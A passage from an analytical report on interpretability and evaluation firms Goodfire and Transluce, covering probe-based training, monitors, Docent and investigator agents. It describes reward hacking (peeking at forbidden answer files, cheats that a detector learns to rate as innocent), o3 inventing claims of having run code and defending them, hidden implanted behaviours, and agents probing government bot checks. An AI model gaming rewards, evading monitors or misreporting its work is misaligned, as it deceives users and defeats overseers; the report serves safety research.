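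That last point is weaker than it looks, because Gemma was never rewarded for a low score from the hallucination probe, so training put little pressure on it to evade that probe. The repair probes are a better test because training directly optimised for their scores. Prasad and colleagues tested whether these probes still picked good repairs when run on the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, and found almost no difference, though in only one training run. They conclude only that learning the behaviour was easier than evading the probe in this case, and that further optimisation might change that.

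Freezing the copy also solves only part of the problem. It stops the model from hiding a fault in its activations, but the model can still learn to write false statements that the original Gemma represents as true. A frozen probe can miss these statements, just as any automated grader can miss errors.

Goodfire's study of November 2026 is a more direct test, since it penalises misbehaviour. The researchers gave models maths puzzles along with a file of answers that they were told not to open, as Booth described. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, which appears to be the paper behind that report, gives the details. A model that solves a puzzle after n attempts earns

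0.8 + 0.2/n

and nothing if it fails, so a success on the first attempt earns 1 and one on the second earns 0.9. Under ordinary training, the rate of peeking rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates and honest solving fell to zero. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for activations that pointed along a direction associated with cheating. Peeking all but stopped within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 0.96 to 0.98. According to *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a penalty along a random direction made no difference, and discarding the attempts that broke the rule did not reliably work either.

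This is good evidence that the fault itself went away, because researchers can count peeks without using the probe. The effect also carried over to chess, where Booth reports that the model trained without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time and the model trained with it less than 1%. But the puzzle rewarded honesty unusually well, because the target was always the lowest number in a given interval, and a model that noticed this could earn the full reward without opening the file. In much real work, cheating earns more reward than an honest attempt. The models were also about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

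Thomas Fel, a co-author at Goodfire, expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the method easier to apply. He also told Booth that when a penalty changes an internal pattern, a recalibrated probe can detect it again, and that more sophisticated statistical tools can find some of what the probe still misses. But recalibration normally requires new examples of the bad behaviour, which someone must be able to recognise without the old probe. This is easy when the cheating consists of opening a file, but much harder for something like deception.

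Work outside Goodfire shows that the danger is real but not inevitable. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, point to research from March 2025 in which monitors' verdicts, once they became part of the reward, reinforced misbehaviour that the monitors missed. (Reward hacking is the technical term for this kind of cheating.) *HACKTRACE* (2026) measured how much depends on the detector and on the size of the penalty. It trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write code with the reward

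R − λψ

where R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 if it doesn't, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the penalty. With λ at 1 or below, a cheat that the monitor catches with certainty still scores at least as well as an honest failure, which gets 0 if the monitor is silent. With λ at 10 the same cheat scores −9.

With the penalty strength λ set to 1, long training with one monitor reduced cheating to 0%, while training with another left it at 50.9%. At λ = 0.5, the first monitor did worse than the second. Even a strong penalty did not always prevent cheating. At λ = 10, a simple detector based on word frequencies started with an AUC of 0.96 but fell to 0.14 by step 240, well below the 0.5 expected from chance. By then it tended to rate cheating as more innocent than honest work, and cheating had returned, making up 46% of the attempts that passed. Two stronger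 monitors kept cheating below 1% under the same penalty.

That detector's failure shows why a drop in flags is poor evidence of improvement when the model was trained to reduce them. But the detector used only text, so its failure doesn't show that a probe on activations would fail too.

Hu and colleagues use a monitor without penalising the attempts it flags. They direct the learning from those attempts into a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also removed cheating that the monitors could not detect. The method adapts gradient routing, which McGrath lists among his inspirations, and it is closer than the hallucination experiment to his idea of choosing what a model learns. The result also counts against the claim on LessWrong that selective learning can help only when developers understand every component.

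A monitor can also keep working after a lot of training that doesn't target it. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built a monitor on an early version of a coding model and found that it still detected reward hacking after reinforcement learning had made the hacking more common. Qu also reduced hacking by using the same internal representation to guide training, but the detection result comes from a model that had not been trained against the monitor.

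McGrath's second answer to the objection is to use one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, would guide training, and slower, more thorough ones would examine the finished model. *HACKTRACE* offers some support for this. When the word-frequency detector failed, a detector that had not been used in training still flagged 96% of the cheats. But those two detectors worked very differently, whereas McGrath concedes that the most successful interpretability tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be.

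Goodfire's own work shows how easily monitoring and training can overlap. In September 2026, *Models know when they’re reward hacking* presented probes that detect reward hacking as a way to monitor models at scale. Less than two months later, the company was penalising an internal signal of reward hacking in training. A customer may want both uses, but should not treat a probe's negative result as independent evidence that the model isn't reward hacking if the model has trained on that probe or one much like it.

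### Better models and the customers who want them

It would be natural for customers to pay more for a model that hallucinates less, which is a better product, than for a monitor, which adds a running cost and helps mostly when something goes wrong. Goodfire's marketing tends to emphasize better models. In its funding announcement, the company cited the hallucination result as an example of what it could do, said it was putting more energy into training, and invited "design partners" who wanted custom frontier models. Nanda thought training on interpretability was only one of several directions for Goodfire and not crucial to its profits, and McGrath confirmed this. A critic in the same discussion doubted it, citing the company's marketing and conversations with people who knew the company well.

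Work that makes a model safer can also make it more capable. In the maths puzzles, the penalty that stopped the cheating also produced a model that solved nearly every puzzle honestly. McGrath promises in the essay that models will learn from fewer examples and from feedback in plain language, which carries far more information than a single reward. Both advances would help anyone trying to build a stronger model, whether or not they care about safety. Goodfire openly wants models to be powerful as well as safe.

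How much this matters depends on who gets the techniques. McGrath said in February that frontier developers were "terrible customers". He argued that each would want exclusive rights, which would require an enormous deal, and that a deal that size would give the developer a strong incentive to copy the technique and cut Goodfire out. His critic replied that buying the whole company would avoid most of these problems, and that a developer could probably add probe-based rewards late in training without rebuilding its systems. Both of the critic's points look stronger now that OpenAI has held talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire and then signed an agreement with it.

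McGrath would not promise to refuse such customers. He wanted to be free to sell them monitors, which he considers almost certainly harmless, and any training method that proved safe enough to deploy. He also allowed for techniques that help alignment while giving "a small but bounded capabilities uplift", such as reducing hallucinations, but he didn't say how to measure the bound.

### What Goodfire has committed itself to

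Goodfire published its safety policy for Ember in December 2024, more than a year before McGrath's essay. The company said it had removed features associated with harmful content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and that it filtered user inputs and model outputs. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed features. Goodfire also promised regular safety audits, open communication about its safety measures and responsible development, but it named no auditor, set no timetable and did not say what result would make it stop. The policy does not mention training on a model's internals.

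McGrath addressed this directly in February 2026. He wrote that possible solutions to the train/test problem would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run, and told his critics that he would endorse the technique for such runs only with "a strong solution". He also committed Goodfire to not working on self-improving superintelligence. One critic welcomed this but asked how it fitted with selling to companies openly pursuing that goal.

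The same critic found Goodfire hard to trust as a judge of these risks because it had asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, some of them secret. McGrath declined to give details but said the company's default paperwork no longer included them. His condition on frontier training is the most specific safeguard Goodfire has offered, and it rests on an essay and a forum comment. It doesn't specify what would count as a strong solution or whether anyone outside Goodfire would help decide whether one had been found.

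## Transluce's tools for examining model behaviour, and what they have found

Transluce mostly starts by studying what a model does, and looks at activations later if it can get them. Of the 29 items on its *Research* page in early November 2026, ten were evaluations of behaviour, eleven were about training AI models to oversee other models, and five were investigations of agents on the public internet. Docent, the tool it supplies to developers, analyses transcripts.

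### How Docent works

A user first loads transcripts into Transluce's *Docent*. According to its documentation, the tool takes logs from common testing programs such as Inspect, Harbor and NeMo Gym, and can also record a model's calls as they happen. Each run includes metadata such as the task, the model and the score.

The user then asks a question in ordinary language. If the question needs only metadata, such as "Display average reward by model", Docent queries the database in a restricted, read-only form of SQL. For questions that require reading the runs, such as why an agent keeps failing, Docent has a language model read the transcripts one by one, describe what is relevant in each, and group similar descriptions into clusters. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the resulting report cites every run behind each claim, so the user can check the transcripts.

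To find out how common a behaviour is, the user writes a rubric describing what counts as an instance of it. A language model, acting as a judge, applies the rubric to every run. People label some runs by hand, and Transluce suggests using their labels to inform the judge.

The citations make false alarms easy to catch, but they don't help find missed cases. Suppose the judge flags 50 runs out of 1,000, and a person who reads the cited passages agrees with 45 of the flags. If 5% of the other 950 runs also show the behaviour, the judge has missed about 48 cases and found fewer than half of the total. Somebody has to read a random sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how many cases the judge missed.

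*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents the tool as a way to find corrupted tasks, fix the software around an agent and notice unexpected behaviour. Its main example is InterCode, a benchmark in which an agent solves tasks by running commands and code. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 68.6% of the tasks. When the researchers used Docent to examine the failures, they saw GPT-4o calling software packages that were missing from the test environment. After they installed the packages, GPT-4o solved 78%. The failure rate fell from 31.4% to 22%, so about three in ten of the original failures came from the test environment rather than the model.

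A corrupted task needs a different repair. If a task lacks a file that the solution depends on, no agent can solve it, and the evaluator must restore the file or drop the task. Dropping failed tasks also raises the score, so readers need to know which tasks were dropped and why. In a safety test, either kind of fault can hide a dangerous capability, for example when the model fails only because a package is missing.

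The transcripts also recorded GPT-4o starting to write nonsense about "chestnut facts" after repeatedly failing at one task, behaviour that no score would show.

A later example shows how much judgement Docent still leaves to its user. GPT-5.1 Codex, an OpenAI coding model, scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), the Docent team reran the benchmark, found a gap of 11.4 points, and compared one model's failed runs with the other's successful runs on the same tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex timed out in 49% of its runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%. The newer model tended to start long jobs, such as training runs and large installations, and the benchmark's instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither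 model timed out, the newer one scored 7 points higher.

The time-outs are a convincing explanation of the lower score. The 7-point lead is weaker evidence that GPT-5.1 Codex is the better model, because excluding every task with a time-out removes the long tasks, where its slow strategies may or may not have worked. Running both models again with more time, or telling them about the limit, would settle the question. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes a framework for making analyses in Docent verifiable, which should help with the quotations and counts but can't replace that experiment.

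Transluce notes that Docent's users also run it on transcripts from reinforcement learning to look for unwanted behaviour while a model is still in training.

### Investigator agents

Docent can find a behaviour only if it occurs in the transcripts, and many of the worst behaviours are rare. An investigator agent is a model that tries to elicit them. The user specifies a behaviour, and the agent searches for prompts that produce it in another model, the target. When Transluce launched in October 2024, it had already tried such an agent on the open-weight Llama 405B and on GPT-4o. The search needs only the target's replies, so it can work on models whose weights outsiders don't have, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

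An investigator can be an ordinary model with good instructions, or a model trained for the work. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes the second kind. The researchers split the problem in two. One investigator takes a rubric R, such as "the speaker persistently picks at their skin", and writes a concrete text that would satisfy it. Another looks for a prompt that makes the target produce that text. A verifier model then reads the target's reply y and scores it by

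log p_v(a | R, y)

where a is the answer that the rubric calls for. A score of 0 means that the verifier is certain the reply fits, and lower scores mean more doubt.

The investigator first learns from ordinary conversations to guess the prompt from the reply. This stage alone is imprecise. When the behaviour to elicit was skin-picking, one investigator at this stage produced a prompt about somebody who couldn't part with their possessions. In the next stages, the researchers reward prompts that score well and steer the investigator away from those it has already found, so that it doesn't keep repeating one successful strategy. The finished investigators elicited harmful answers to every request in a subset of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and the target hallucinations in 85% of cases.

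Rewarding success works only if the investigator sometimes succeeds. If a bad reply has a probability of one in a million, 100 samples will almost certainly contain none, and the investigator can't tell a promising prompt from a useless one. But if y is any one reply that shows the behaviour, then

P(behaviour | prompt) ≥ p(y | prompt)

and anyone who can compute the probability that the target gives to a chosen text can calculate the right-hand side without waiting for y to turn up. Transluce's "propensity bound" builds on this idea, using many possible replies. A summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page, says that Transluce's agents used the bound to guide their search and found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. The targets were open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, for which the probabilities are easy to get.

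### The test of o3 in April 2025

Transluce used Docent and investigator agents on a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. Human prompters and investigator agents had more than 1,000 conversations with it, and the researchers searched the transcripts for surprising behaviour. They found that o3 often claimed to have done things it hadn't done and couldn't do.

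In these tests, o3 couldn't run code, but it would say it had used a Python program to reach an answer. When challenged, it tended to defend this claim by making up more details. One user asked for a large random prime number, and o3 gave a number that wasn't prime and said it had checked it with a program. When the user objected, o3 said it had made a copying mistake. In another conversation, it said it had run the code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT.

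The researchers then tested other OpenAI models and found that the earlier reasoning models o1 and o3-mini made similar false claims. Reasoning models as a group did so more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason at length before they answer. Transluce suggested two possible causes for this difference. Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers may teach a model to sound as though it did the work. OpenAI also discarded a reasoning model's chain of thought between turns, so a model asked how it had reached an earlier answer no longer had the record and might make one up. Transluce couldn't test either idea properly from outside because it had neither the training data nor the hidden reasoning.

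OpenAI's own tests found that a different kind of falsehood was also more common in o3 than in two earlier models. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions, compared with 16% for o1 and 14.8% for o3-mini. OpenAI said this was because o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more right ones and more wrong ones. That may explain some of the PersonQA result, but not why a model would describe a program it never ran. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said publicly what, if anything, it did about Transluce's finding.

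The 1,000 conversations can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users met this behaviour, because the prompters and agents were looking for problems and the released o3 had tools, including Python, according to OpenAI's system card. The test is good evidence of what the tested version of o3 would do without tools. It provides little evidence about OpenAI's current models, since OpenAI now marks the system card as describing a system no longer in production.

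### What Transluce has found in current models

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six recent open-weight models, with over 175,000 annotated transcripts. Each pattern starts from a single user prompt. In one search method, the team read the model's internals and evolved prompts step by step towards a chosen behaviour. In the other, they generated and tested a very large number of prompts. They then grouped similar prompts and sampled many replies to each to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Some patterns appear in 1% of replies and others in nearly all.

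Many of the patterns are harmless. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Among the harmful ones, Inkling, another of the six models, made a sexual advance to a user who had asked how to clean grout. Nemotron 3 Ultra gave instructions for self-harm to someone who wanted a ritual to seal a promise with a friend, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B told a user with heavy medical bills to end his life for his family's sake. Chowdhury and colleagues say they don't yet have good explanations for the patterns. The size of the catalogue doesn't show how common such replies are in normal use, because the team went looking for them. The catalogue is mainly useful to companies that build products on these models and would otherwise inherit the faults without knowing.

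Transluce's August 2026 evaluation covers the closed models that most people use. Transluce simulated over 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in a mental health crisis and 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Judge models scored each conversation for 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of the behaviours have a well understood effect on people in crisis, and the other seven are more exploratory.

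The newer models did much better. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The remaining problems tended to arise when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, recent models often helped with creative writing even when details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide. Transluce acknowledges that it could test the older models only through the API, because their developers had withdrawn them from the chatbot apps, where they may have behaved differently.

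OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access, which let it compare current models in the companies' apps with the same models in the API. Apart from banners that direct users to help, the apps were not generally safer than the API. This finding is useful to outside evaluators, because most of them test only the API and none could have established it without the companies' cooperation.

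Transluce published the transcripts, simulated users and rubrics, so others can check the results, but developers can also train their models on the test. In 2024, a commenter on the founding letter warned that people would "Goodhart" any public metric, improving the number without improving what it is supposed to measure. The commenter noted that an organisation that runs a test as a service at least knows how many times each developer has tried it.

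Some of Transluce's recent work needs no cooperation from AI developers. Its *Incident Investigations* reports track AI agents through the traces they leave on the public internet, in particular on urlquery.net, a service that opens web addresses and publicly records the results. On 30 September 2026, Transluce described agents that appeared to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from American and Canadian government websites. A volunteer's post in October reported that agents running on MiniMax, GLM and Grok models had tried to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs, but it did not establish that any of them succeeded. In other cases, the investigators couldn't tell which model was responsible or who was running it, information that a developer could look up in its own records.

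### Errors of the model judges

Nearly all of these results depend on a language model to judge whether a behaviour occurred. In a talk published as *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, one of Transluce's founders said that even people find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy, so a judge often has no settled standard to meet. Transluce treats this as unfinished work, and the MATS page *Sarah Schwettmann, Jacob Steinhardt*, where the two founders offer projects to trainee researchers, lists one on building robust judges for Docent.

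WeirdChat gives the clearest example of a judge's errors. Its first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a harmful recommendation. An automated search makes such errors worse because it keeps whatever the judge accepts, and so drifts towards cases the judge gets wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues dealt with this by turning each rubric into a series of yes/no questions. A person labelled transcripts from the search, and where the judge's labels differed, another model rewrote the rubric. They repeated this until the labels matched consistently.

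This procedure is better at removing false alarms than at finding missed cases, because people saw only what the search found. False alarms also matter more when a behaviour is rare, as they do for Goodfire's monitor. If 1% of replies show the behaviour, a judge that wrongly flags another 1% would roughly double the measured rate. Gemma 4 31B judged all the transcripts, though it is also one of the six models in the catalogue. If it doesn't recognise a fault when committing it, it may also miss that fault when judging.

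For the mental health evaluation, Transluce checked its judges against human labels and automated diagnostics, and used anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic to compare its simulated users with real ones. A judge's mistakes would have to be very uneven to produce a fall from above 69% to below 36%, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two recent models whose scores are a few points apart.

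### From activations to sentences

Transluce's other line of work tries to describe in words what happens inside a model. Its first tool of this kind wrote descriptions of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. A language model is given passages in which a neuron fires strongly, with the relevant words marked, and proposes several descriptions. A simulator, which is given only the description, then predicts where the neuron will fire in other text. If the description is "names of rivers" and the neuron also fires when "Amazon" means the retailer, the simulator gets those passages wrong and the description scores lower. The researchers keep the description that produces the best predictions and use these descriptions to train the model that writes them.

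Transluce called the results state of the art in its founding letter. It also built an interface for searching the descriptions and steering the neurons. One demonstration used a famous mistake, in which a model says that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Neurons for Bible verses were active when the model made this mistake, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the researchers turned those neurons down, the model often got the answer right.

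Cammarata's labels for neurons needed much the sort of test that simulation provides, and his technical companion paper has now applied it. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Goodfire published on 10 November, tested descriptions by simulation and three other methods and concluded that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so the result still lacks an outside replication. But Transluce had published a related result a year earlier, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, and because the two rival suppliers reached similar views, it is less likely that either is mistaken.

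Even with accurate descriptions, there are far too many neurons for a person to read through. Huang, Choi and colleagues therefore trained an assistant to answer questions about a model directly (*Predictive Concept Decoders*, 2025). Its encoder turns the model's activations into a short list of concepts, and its decoder uses only that list and a question to predict what the model will do. Training compares the prediction with what the model did and adjusts both parts together.

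According to *Predictive Concept Decoders*, this design is attractive because the model's own behaviour provides the answers, so nobody has to label the training data. With more training, the assistants became more accurate and easier to interpret. They could also reveal things that a model hid or failed to report, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats its safeguards), a secret hint about the right answer, or a concept implanted by researchers.

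But a correct prediction doesn't guarantee that the list means what it appears to mean. The encoder and decoder learn together, so they could come to use a concept labelled "cooking" to signal something else. The training signal is also missing for the questions that matter most to safety. For example, there is no record of whether a model meant to deceive, as there is of whether it refused a request.

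In November 2025 Transluce trained models to explain their own computations, and found that a model generally explained itself better than another model could, even a more capable one. In August 2026 it reported on scaling "activation oracles" to target models with a trillion parameters. An activation oracle is a model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them.

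Anthropic has built a comparable tool for Claude. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, one half of the tool turns an activation into a sentence, the other half tries to rebuild the activation from that sentence, and Anthropic rewards the pair for an accurate copy. In a check that Transluce could not have run from outside Anthropic, the sentences suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, though in most of them it hardly ever said so.

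### What Transluce can do without the weights

| Tool | What it needs | Can Transluce use it on a closed model without the developer's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Docent | Transcripts | Yes, on conversations it generates with released models |
| Investigator agents that work from replies | Prompts and replies | Yes |
| Investigator agents that use the propensity bound | The probability that the target gives to a chosen text | Usually not, though a prompt found on an open model may also work on a closed one |
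| Neuron descriptions, concept decoders, activation oracles | Activations | No |
| Incident investigations | Public web records | Yes, but often without learning which model it was |

*AuditBench* (2026) offers a test of how much access to a model's internals helps an investigator, and therefore how much Transluce loses by working from outside. It consists of 56 models in which researchers implanted hidden behaviours that the models don't reveal when asked. An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to discover each behaviour, 16 times for every combination of model and tools. Some tools only sampled the model's output in unusual ways, for instance by writing the start of its reply or making it write the user's side of the conversation. Others read its activations or steered it towards revealing the behaviour.

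The activation tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the model, especially those in which another model wrote a wide variety of prompts. This is encouraging for a supplier with only API access. It may not hold for a stronger investigator, because *AuditBench* also found that tools that worked well on their own often failed to help the agent, and Haiku 4.5, a small model, may not have been able to use the evidence. Implanted behaviours may also be easier to provoke than ones that arise naturally in training.

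Developers probably withhold things that matter more to Transluce than model weights. Its o3 test required access to the model before its public release, and its mental health evaluation used private usage data and access to the apps. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot at OpenAI to review the company's internal alignment evaluations, which no outsider could examine through an API.

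## Whether selling tools changes what developers do: the arguments and the public record

Transluce needed developers' cooperation for its o3 test and its comparison of chatbot apps, and Goodfire's main tools can't run on a closed model without the developer's cooperation. Both organisations nonetheless hope that supplying developers will change how those developers build and release models. The argument for this slightly predates both organisations.

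### The case for supplying developers

Eric Ho published his version, *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (Ho, 2023), about six months before he co-founded Goodfire. His argument was mostly financial. He wrote that donations limit how fast a nonprofit can grow, while a company with venture capital can grow much faster and attract people who would never work for a charity. He guessed that businesses would eventually spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance, or roughly $5 billion to $9 billion for every $100 billion of AI spending. He also argued that a startup could begin with its customers' everyday problems and move on to long-term risks once it was established.

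*There should be more alignment-driven startups* argues that safety organisations often raise too little money too late, then spend time on fundraising that they could have spent on research. *Don't default to nonprofit* describes Manifund, a nonprofit that charges a 5% fee on donations made through its platform. The fee ties Manifund's income to how useful donors and grantees find it, whereas a grant depends on persuading a funder.

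Ho was right about the capital. Goodfire raised $207 million in three rounds between August 2024 and February 2026, while Transluce set a one-year fundraising target of $11 million. These figures don't show how much influence the money brings.

Once Goodfire was running, the investor Sonya Huang asked Ho in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* why interpretability needed a separate company when OpenAI and Anthropic had their own teams. Ho replied that researchers inside a developer mostly study that developer's models, while an independent company can work on language, image, video and genomics models with different architectures and apply what it learns from one to the next. He also thought the field needed a third party's view, and said many of Goodfire's researchers had joined because they agreed.

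Transluce's Docent is the best example of one tool with many kinds of users. Besides developers, Transluce lists as users the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Palisade, government evaluators, universities and the hedge fund Bridgewater. Builders of two agent benchmarks, HAL and SWE-bench, also used Transluce's systems to improve them. A developer that never used Docent could therefore see its models' scores change because someone else had used it to fix a benchmark.

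Transluce's founders put more weight on norms, so they planned in their founding letter to bring developers' internal assessments up to a public standard. Transluce has since set up the AI Evaluator Forum, which published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum access, transparency and independence that an outside evaluation should have. Evaluators can cite it when a developer offers them less. But the standard isn't binding, and a developer can look for an evaluator willing to accept weaker terms.

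Pressure could also come from businesses that run models without training them. Ho expected these businesses to need audits too, since anyone who fine-tunes a model can easily strip out its safeguards. Roelof Botha of Sequoia Capital later suggested that Goodfire could judge the biases of open-weight models. Ho agreed, and also wanted to compare successive versions of a model to catch changes like the one that made GPT-4o extremely flattering for a time. A bank that can monitor the activations of an open-weight model might ask OpenAI for something similar on a closed one. OpenAI would have reason to consider the request if the bank could switch to the open model without losing much quality.

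### The case against

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research answered Ho's post with two stories of how a safety company could go wrong. In the first, the company builds a product to fund safety research, then keeps moving its best people to the product because it needs the product to survive. In the second, the company sets out to evaluate the most advanced models because they are the riskiest, but finds that only a few organisations make them, while many customers with ordinary models would pay well for tests of their own applications. Each step is easy to justify at the time, and eventually the company has investors who came only for the product and staff who only want to ship it.

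Ho agreed that the business model had to fit the mission. Another commenter objected that Hobbhahn's points all amounted to saying that people do better safety work when they don't have to worry about profit, which is useful only to those with another source of funds. Apollo itself later spun off a for-profit entity, citing the ability to scale, according to *Don't default to nonprofit*. This is consistent with Hobbhahn's claim that profitable safety work was possible but hard.

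His argument concerns what a supplier chooses to work on. A supplier that stays with frontier models has a different problem, which is that its customers can do the work themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have interpretability teams, with access to the weights and no need for a contract. Roughly, the most that a developer should pay for an outside tool is

c + t − r

where c is the cost of building an equivalent, t is the value of having it sooner, and r is the expected cost of letting outsiders near the company's secrets. When suppliers publish their methods, c falls. As the in-house team gains experience, t falls too. For a large developer with a model it guards closely, r may be bigger than either.

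In 2023, Ho thought frontier developers wanted red-teaming, evaluations and labelled data from outsiders, but he didn't mention interpretability. He expected a small market with a few valuable contracts. In 2026, his co-founder Tom McGrath was still calling frontier developers "terrible customers".

A sale doesn't oblige the developer to act on what the tool finds. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies. Their complaint about interpretability was that "detection is not prevention". The index recommended that OpenAI's leadership give up its power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Executives who can overrule their own safety staff can also overrule a contractor. A finding is most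 likely to affect a company's decisions when the company has committed in advance to a response, such as not releasing a model that fails a given test. But the index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach their own red lines.

Developers can also hire the people who might otherwise criticise or supply them. In a June 2026 newsletter, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026), Celia Ford wrote that several economists and philosophers had just left universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had gone to OpenAI. Professors in these subjects have median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Ford thought that access might tempt them even more than money, since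 so much about AI can be seen only from inside. She compared them to regulators who move back and forth between an agency and the industry it regulates. Even experts who stay outside may soften their criticism if they hope for a job later, though Ford acknowledged that employees of AI companies have been surprisingly willing to criticise their employers.

Her examples are not interpretability researchers, and in that field much of the visible movement of staff has been towards the suppliers. McGrath left Google DeepMind, and Nick Cammarata used to work at OpenAI. Goodfire also recruited Lee Sharkey, whose group at Apollo Research pioneered sparse autoencoders for language models, and Owen Lewis, a senior scientist who worked on coding agents at Google. Transluce says it regularly competes with top AI companies for staff and wins. So far, a well-funded supplier can hold on to scarce researchers.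 Departures are a greater danger for a small nonprofit, where losing two or three researchers could end a project.

### What would give a supplier bargaining power

Suppose a developer offers a supplier $2 million a year on condition that it publishes nothing. A supplier with $20 million of other income can refuse, but one with $1 million may have to dismiss most of its staff if it does. The developer would therefore get different terms from the two, even if their tools and intentions were equally good. A supplier also has to choose whether to use its bargaining power to ask for a higher price or for terms that affect its influence on the developer, such as earlier access, the right to publish, or a written response to each finding.

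A supplier's rare skills help it only until others learn them. This is a problem for the plan to spread norms by working in the open, because developers can copy a method that everybody can check. Transluce accepts this, since its mission is to spread the methods. Goodfire also publishes many of its methods, but it has investors to repay, so it needs to stay ahead or keep some things private.

Other income makes a supplier's threat to drop a customer believable. When Transluce appealed for donations, losing every customer would have cost it about 20% of its funding. It wanted to build its customer revenue into a sustainable business and use donations for public-interest work that customers wouldn't buy. As that business grows, losing a large customer would hurt more. Access to unreleased models is already harder for Transluce to replace than money, because donors can't provide it.

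Transluce can also put pressure on developers without a contract, by testing released models and publishing the results. It says that small, specialised models found ways around the safeguards on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in every frontier system it tried. It also says that its report on o3 got more views on social media than OpenAI's announcement of the model. A developer may prefer to hear about such problems early and in private, and so have a reason to give Transluce access.

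OpenAI doesn't seem to have punished Transluce for this kind of publicity by withdrawing access. After the unflattering o3 report of April 2025, it gave Transluce special access for the mental health evaluation and then agreed to the pilot inside the company. This is some evidence against the view that a supplier must stay quiet to keep its access, but it comes from a single relationship, and nobody outside that relationship knows what Transluce chose not to publish.

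### Who buys from Goodfire

Goodfire's customer list is a test of both cases. If supply is a route to influence over frontier developers, some of them ought to appear on it. These are the main organisations that had publicly worked with Goodfire as customers or partners by October 2026:

| Organisation | What it is | Work with Goodfire |
|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | Online retailer | Detecting private data in messages |
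| Apollo Research | Evaluator of frontier models | Early research use of Ember |
| Haize Labs | AI testing company | Red-teaming by altering features |
| Arc Institute | Biology research nonprofit | Interpreting its DNA model, Evo 2 |
| Radical AI | Materials science organisation | Scientific discovery, from August 2025 |
| Prima Mente | Healthcare AI startup | Finding signs of Alzheimer's disease in what its model had learned |
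| Mayo Clinic | Hospital and research group | Interpreting genomics models |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud company | Named as a partner in February 2026, without details |
| Baseten | Host for other companies' models | Monitoring open-weight models |

None of them is among the nine leading AI companies that the Future of Life Institute grades. Microsoft comes closest, since it trains its own language models and sells access to other companies' models, but Goodfire doesn't say whether the partnership involves either business. Most of the named work is in biology, medicine and materials. SiliconANGLE (2026) described Prima Mente as one of Goodfire's first customers, and Goodfire presented the Mayo Clinic collaboration as a way to find out what genomics models have learned.

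Goodfire's homepage, *Understand and debug your AI model*, had much the same balance in May 2026. Its examples included a model of heart ultrasound videos, a robot whose unstable behaviour Goodfire traced to brittle internal features, and an image-style generator that proposed about 30% more viable materials. The language-model examples dealt with hallucinations and with models that keep reasoning after they have settled on an answer. Cutting that reasoning short saved up to 68% of the tokens. A frontier developer would value that saving, but the homepage did not list one as a buyer.

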